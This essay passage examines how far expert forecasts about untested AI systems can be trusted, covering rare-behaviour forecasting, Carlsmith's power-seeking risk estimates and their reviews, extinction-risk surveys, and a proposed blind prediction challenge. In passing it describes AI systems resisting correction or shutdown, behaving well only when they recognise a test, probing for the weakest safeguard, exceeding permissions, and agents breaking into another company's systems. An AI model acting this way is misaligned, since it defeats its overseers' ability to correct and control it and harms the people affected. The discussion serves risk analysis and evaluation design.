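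A developer can't tell from loss alone what a model will be able to do. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth as much computing. The predictions worked well for most levels of difficulty, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. Another task tested whether models could judge if a bet was wise without being swayed by how it turned out. Larger models had done steadily worse on it until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

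Developers have also had some success predicting rare behaviour. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 about 5% of the time. At that rate, it would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. Testing a million times is expensive, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) looks for a pattern in the near misses.

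For each question in a modest sample, researchers estimated the probability that a model would respond in a particular harmful way, such as by helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. Most of these probabilities were tiny. The largest one rose predictably as the sample grew, because a larger sample is more likely to include an especially risky question. The researchers extended that pattern to forecast the risk for up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested.

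Like the loss forecast, the method has the advantage that only the quantity changes. It applies to the same model and assumes that later questions come from the same mix as the sample. If people start using the model for something new, or a company connects it to tools it didn't have during the test, the riskiest questions may be of a kind the sample never included.

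## Confidence in predictions about untested AI systems

The most successful AI forecasts have stayed close to conditions already measured. The most disputed predictions concern a system that nobody has built, one able to defeat human attempts to correct it or switch it off. If such a system had harmful aims, people might be unable to recover from its first serious failure and use the experience to build a safer one.

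Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make this problem central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they divide AI development into the time before AI systems could kill everyone if they preferred to, and the time after. Researchers can test safety methods only in the first period but need them to work in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to testing whether a co-worker would make a safe dictator by putting him in charge of a town for a while, where he may behave well because the townspeople can still beat him up.

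They consider two ways around the problem. Researchers could trick a weaker AI into thinking it had a chance to take over, but an AI that falls for the trick differs from one that can find a real chance. Researchers could also study an AI's internal workings and predict what it would do with a real chance. That would require a theory of how those workings change as AI systems become more capable, and nobody could fully test the theory beforehand.

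### Twelve reviews of one report

The nearest thing to a round robin on this question began with a report by Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks one route to catastrophe into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying them gives

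0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.05

or a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070.

Open Philanthropy sent the report to outside reviewers with a standard questionnaire. *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner, 2021) shows the instructions, which told anyone wanting to comment on the draft to make a separate copy. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects twelve of the reviews and adds a later exercise with 21 superforecasters.

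| Step | Carlsmith | Reviewers | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms humans at important tasks | 65% | 10% to over 99% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look useful | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
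| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | Below 1% to 95% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Below 0.1% to 98% | 40% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **0.00002% to over 77%** | **1%** |

Soares, one of the reviewers, merged several steps, so his figures count only in the last row. The reviewer who gave the sixth step less than 0.1% may have misread it, and everyone else who answered gave it at least 50%.

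The highest overall estimate is almost four million times the lowest, but seven of the twelve reviewers gave 3.5% or less, so their estimates differ by at most 3.5 percentage points. The median is just under 3%. The standard deviation is about 26 percentage points, or about 9 without the two highest estimates.

These reviewers did not make blind predictions in the Sandia sense. They had seen Carlsmith's numbers, which probably pulled their own estimates closer together, and the last review was added to the collection about two years after Aschenbrenner wrote his review. There is also no measured result to check their estimates against. Even if the catastrophe never happens, a reviewer who gave it a 12% chance won't necessarily have been wrong.

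Some of the spread came from the method of multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. Ben Garfinkel's six answers multiply to 0.4%, but he wrote in the discussion of the reviews that he would have expected "closer to a couple percent". Daniel Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Both had reason to suspect that a long chain of steps makes the total too low. A reviewer who is reluctant to go above 99%, and so gives 99% to each of ten practically certain steps, ends up with a total about 10% too low.

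Soares and another reviewer, Eli Lifland, prefer to start from what has to go right for humanity to survive. A long chain of those conditions would lower the estimated chance of survival in the same way, so the choice of framework can raise or lower the estimate of risk. The teams that analysed a reactor's backup water supply in the 1980s had a similar problem with their fault trees. When they all used the same tree, the ratio between their highest and lowest estimates fell from 36 to 9, whereas Carlsmith's reviewers mostly shared his steps and still disagreed enormously.

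Carlsmith raised his own estimate from 5% to over 10% within about a year, according to *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary of his report.

### Current estimates of catastrophe

The largest survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that the group collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses and received replies from about 10%. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. In the 2023 round, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

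About half the researchers gave at least 10%, and about a quarter gave at least 25%. A low response rate makes it hard to know whether the people who replied were unusually worried. Self-selection can have a large effect. When the organisers of a Harvard event on AI risk asked their audience a similar question beforehand, the mean answer was 50.5%.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel a narrower question. Experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, once assuming slow AI progress until 2030 and once assuming rapid progress (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*).

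Several researchers at AI companies publicly gave much higher estimates in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the risk above 10% within a decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two more estimates, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

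| Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, no date | Median 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow AI progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | Median 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid AI progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | Median 10% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction within ten years | Over 10% |
| Irving, 2026 | Extinction, no date | About 50% |
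| Williams, 2026 | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

Part of this disagreement is about the question. Williams assumes that nobody intervenes, for instance, while the AI Impacts survey makes no such assumption. Wording can matter even when two questions seem to mean nearly the same thing. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but expected it to be possible to automate every occupation only by 2098. (Both are the years by which they thought it as likely as not.)

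Clearer questions wouldn't remove the disagreement. In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more and another quarter at 0.25% or less, although they all had the same question and months to argue about it. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a 2023 project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a 250-fold difference between a sceptical group (0.1%) and a concerned group (25%). The institute chose its participants because they disagreed, so a gap between such groups can't show how far experts in general differ.

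An expert's error bars don't capture disagreement between experts. Murphy and colleagues found that experts' uncertainty about their own answers and the differences between experts each accounted for roughly half the variation in the panel's forecasts. If "variation" means variance, error bars that account for both sources should be about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's.

### The argument from the challenges

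The engineering results suggest an argument about how much to trust any one of these experts:

1. Competent teams with the same information often disagree by more than repeated tests vary.
2. The typical error of a group is at least as large as the spread of its predictions.
3. For untested AI systems there is less agreed theory than in engineering, less relevant data and a longer extrapolation.
4. A single expert's prediction about such a system therefore deserves less confidence than a single entry in an engineering challenge.

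The engineering evidence supports the claim that expert predictions often differ widely, but no stronger claim. Teams agreed fairly well about the two-column bridge bent. Many contests also tested only one specimen, so nobody knows how much the results would have varied if more had been tested.

The spread of a set of predictions sets a mathematical lower limit on their root-mean-square error, provided they share a target. In a fracture challenge, the target is the measured force. For Carlsmith's reviewers, it would have to be the probability best supported by the evidence they had. If there is one such probability, their root-mean-square distance from it is at least 26 percentage points. Some philosophers doubt that evidence always supports a single probability, and reviewers who know different things can reasonably give different answers. In either case, any one of the twelve reviewers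 might still have been almost exactly right.

The Sandia teams disagreed about how metal fails, but they all used the same laws of mechanics. AI researchers have no comparable set of laws for predicting what a highly capable system would do. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers, reports that researchers disagree even about whether AI systems could improve themselves in an accelerating cycle.

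In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain that scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact, though none has happened in recorded history. Scientists have data on thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones, because the same physics governs both.

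AI has begun to cause small accidents too. In the summer of 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. But nobody knows whether a permanent loss of control would be a larger version of the same kind of accident. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction, and that this estimate would describe today's technology rather than the future systems people worry about.

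Yudkowsky and Soares use Newton's laws to illustrate the danger of a long extrapolation. Before 1900, those laws had passed a huge number of tests, and one of the few signs of trouble was a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Yet anyone who relied on them to steer a spacecraft at close to the speed of light would have failed. The example shows that a theory can pass many tests and then fail under new conditions, but not how often this happens. Engineers also routinely extrapolate with success.

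Blind engineering challenges give only limited reason to doubt expert predictions about AI, because the two kinds of prediction differ in form. Most challenge entries were precise numbers for deliberately difficult problems. An AI expert who puts a probability "somewhere between 1% and 50%" has already admitted to knowing very little, and the challenge results give no reason to trust that range less than a predicted force of 8,017 newtons. The results mainly count against experts who claim to be nearly sure, or who insist that a probability is 10% rather than 5%.

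### Four replies

Experts can sometimes predict a coarse outcome without predicting the details precisely. In Sandia's 2012 challenge, every team predicted one of the two routes that the cracks actually took, even though their numerical predictions varied widely. But most teams were wrong about whether the missile would go through the wall. A yes-or-no outcome is easy to predict when the system is far from the threshold, because even large errors leave the answer unchanged. Whether humans will lose control of AI may be easier to predict than how or when, but experts disagree about which side of the threshold future systems will be on, so asking for the coarser answer doesn't help them much.

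Some measures of AI follow smooth trends, as training loss did for GPT-4. Experts can also agree closely about the near future. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, forecasters predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

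The groups' forecasts diverged further into the future. Superforecasters expected that figure to reach eight hours in 2028, experts in 2030 and the public in 2037. These are also medians, so they don't show how much people within each group disagreed. Even a good forecast of what a system can do doesn't establish what it will do when it has the opportunity.

The most serious objection is that companies release AI gradually, so there may never be a sudden jump into the unknown. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for discussing reactors and spacecraft that failed but not the ones that worked. The essay also rejects their analogy of a person climbing a ladder in the dark, where the top rung explodes, because experience with AI so far doesn't suggest a single fatal threshold.

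A commenter on *A non-review* replies that even gradual progress leads from a stage where people can learn from failures to one where a failure kills them. However slow the progress is, somebody has to use what is known in the first stage to predict what will happen in the second.

Releasing slightly stronger AI systems one at a time makes each prediction easier, much as measurements during construction help a soil engineer, provided there is a warning before the failure and someone can stop the work. However, clay behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, while an AI system that recognised a test might behave well during it and badly afterwards. A series of good results from an AI system would therefore be less reassuring than the same series from an embankment.

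Finally, engineers build safely despite poor predictions, so perhaps AI developers can as well. For current systems, developers have some protections that work like safety margins in case they have misjudged a model. They can give an agent access to far fewer files than it could probably handle safely, require a person to approve anything irreversible, or keep a capable model away from the public.

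It is much less clear that safety margins would work for a system able to defeat correction. An engineer can make a beam 50% stronger than it needs to be because load and strength can both be measured as forces. Nobody has a unit for how strongly a system might resist control, so we can't say what a factor of 1.5 would be. A capable system with harmful aims might also search for the weakest safeguard, which the load on a bridge doesn't do. A safeguard that had held a thousand times could then fail as soon as the system found a way around it.

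### Which way the conclusion cuts

If predictions about untested AI systems deserve little confidence, that applies to predictions of safety as well as disaster. In *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Soares told Scripps News that he considers extinction the most likely outcome. At the other extreme, the philosopher David Thorstad's answers to Carlsmith's questionnaire multiplied to 0.00002%, or about one in five million, partly because he gave 0.1% to the step about safe systems being harder to build and 0.5% to humanity losing power permanently.

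Very small probabilities can be reasonable, since most imaginable things won't happen. But if someone gives disputed claims about future technology a one-in-a-thousand chance, only about one in a thousand such claims should come true. The record on AI makes it hard to believe that anyone is this accurate. Superforecasters, for example, gave a 2.3% chance to a gold-medal mathematics result that AI systems achieved by the deadline.

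A single percentage also doesn't show how much of it reflects evidence. Lohn suggests dividing confidence into three parts: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who says "25%" might mean 25% certainty of catastrophe, 75% certainty of safety and no ignorance, or might mean 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%. In the second case, the known evidence still favours safety by three to one, but there is hardly any of it. Policymakers might react very differently to those two statements. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, seems closer to the second. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying "Nobody knows how to estimate it" and that 10% within a decade isn't unreasonable.

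Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI. A forecaster could justify such an estimate with similar past cases, a reliable theory or a good forecasting record. But they argue that extinction from AI has no similar past cases and no reliable theory, and that a good record on elections or wars is little evidence that a forecaster can predict it.

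Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster's track record can't reveal a habit of exaggerating very rare risks. If one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%, the second will overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the first forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

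Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on the other 99% of events hides the difference between them. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical wherever the true probability was above 1%, and a similar calculation gives roughly 100,000 questions under either rule. That is far fewer, but still too many to be practical.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to suspect that estimates of extinction risk are too high. People who think AI is extraordinarily powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk.

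A reader commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how the two can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader also asked why a policy should have to work if the risk is low but not if it is high. This is a good objection to the essay's forecast about restrictions, but it doesn't answer the essay's political argument that a government needs a reason most people could accept before it limits what they may do.

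The case for precaution starts from the difficulty of justifying a tiny probability under this much uncertainty. Suppose a minister thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that Kokotajlo's 65% is about right, and otherwise sees no risk. The minister's estimate should then be 6.5%, which is more than enough to justify serious effort. To get it below 0.1%, the minister would have to be more than 99.8% sure that Kokotajlo is wrong.

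Taken too far, this reasoning would entitle anyone with an alarming theory to public money. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to Pascal's wager, in which even a minute chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else. The minister therefore needs some evidence before giving a theory a one-in-ten chance of being right. Some systems have already broken out of their tests, which is evidence of that kind but falls far short of showing that 65% is right.

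Precaution is easier to justify than the probabilities are, because a government can lift an unnecessary restriction but can't undo a permanent loss of control. Restrictions still do harm, by delaying medicines and possibly giving less careful developers a lead, so uncertainty alone doesn't settle whether to halt development. It better supports measures that keep the choice open, such as testing before release and a practised way to withdraw a model, and finding out how well experts can predict the next system.

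### A blind challenge on a forthcoming model

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. Nobody can safely test a prediction of extinction, but people could test predictions about how a model will behave if its developer plans to release it in, say, six months. An independent organiser, such as a government testing institute, could recruit 40 teams from universities, companies and forecasting groups to make these predictions, and the developer's own staff would also enter.

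The packet's calibration data would be the previous model's results on a set of practice tasks, with complete records of what it did. The packet would also give the new model's planned amount of training, its tools, its exact instructions and the rule for scoring each action, with 50 marked examples. The organiser would answer every question in writing and send the answers to all the teams.

Six quantities would cover different distances from the calibration data:

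| Quantity of interest | What the teams can extrapolate from |
|---|---|
| Score on an established programming test | A trend over many earlier models |
| Share of 200 office tasks in which the model exceeds its permissions | The previous model on similar tasks |
| The same share on tasks ten times as long | The previous model on shorter tasks |
| The same share when 20 copies work together | The previous model working alone |
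| Most common of five listed kinds of violation | The previous model's violations |
| Share of harmful answers after extra training on insecure code | Published experiments on other models |

The organiser could then see whether errors grow as the teams predict results further from what they know. The programming score provides a comparison, since the teams should predict it well. Including the most common violation tests whether a coarse outcome is easier to predict.

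For each number, teams would submit a best estimate, a range they think has a 50% chance of containing the result, and a wider range they think has a 90% chance. They would also give the probability that each of the five kinds of violation will be the most common. They would seal all their answers before the developer finished training. Training seldom goes exactly to plan, so the organiser would then tell teams how much training was actually used and let them revise their answers once, with both the original and revised answers counting.

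Unlike a steel supplier, the developer could spoil the test by training the model to behave well on the specific tasks, if it knew them. The organiser would therefore keep the tasks secret until the developer had handed over a finished copy of the model, and would run the main tests on that copy. The testers wouldn't see the predictions.

A model can respond differently each time, so the testers would run each of the 200 tasks ten times. If the model exceeded its permissions in 6% of the 2,000 runs and the runs were independent, the standard error would be about 0.5 percentage points. If all ten runs of a task always went the same way, there would in effect be only 200 results, and the standard error would be 1.7 points. Two groups of testers should each do the whole set, as two laboratories did for Sandia.

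Repeated runs of one model, like repeated measurements of one steel plate, still don't show how much nominally identical models differ. To learn that, the developer would have to train several models, which is far too expensive for a large model. It could repeat the extra training on insecure code five times from different random starting points, which would at least measure test variability for that quantity.

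The score should reward bounds that are narrow and contain the answer. For 90% bounds, a standard rule adds the width of the interval to 20 times the distance by which it misses, and the lowest total wins. If the measured rate is 6%, a team that predicted 2% to 20% scores 18. A team that predicted 7% to 9% scores 2 + 20 × 1, or 22, so it loses even though the midpoint of its interval is closer to the answer. For 50% bounds, the multiplier is 4. Rates of rare behaviour need to be scored on a logarithmic scale, because otherwise a team that predicts 0.1% when the answer is 1% receives almost no penalty for a tenfold error.

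The organiser would publish every entry along with the spread, the shared bias and the coverage. The organiser should also score two simple baselines, the average of all the predictions and the assumption that the new model will behave exactly like the old one. An expert's prediction adds something only if it scores better than the second baseline.

The challenge could also test whether extra data makes the teams' predictions more accurate or only more alike. The organiser might give a randomly chosen half of the teams results from a half-trained version of the model, then compare their predictions with those of the other teams. It would take several rounds, each on a different model, to estimate how strongly the teams' errors were correlated.

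Even a long series of prediction tests couldn't show what a system would do once it was able to defeat correction, because the testers could always switch off the models they tested. A model might also recognise the test, and the teams would then be predicting how it behaves when someone is watching. If the teams did badly, there would be little reason to trust their confident predictions about stronger systems. Good results would show that they can predict the next model when a mistake does no lasting harm.
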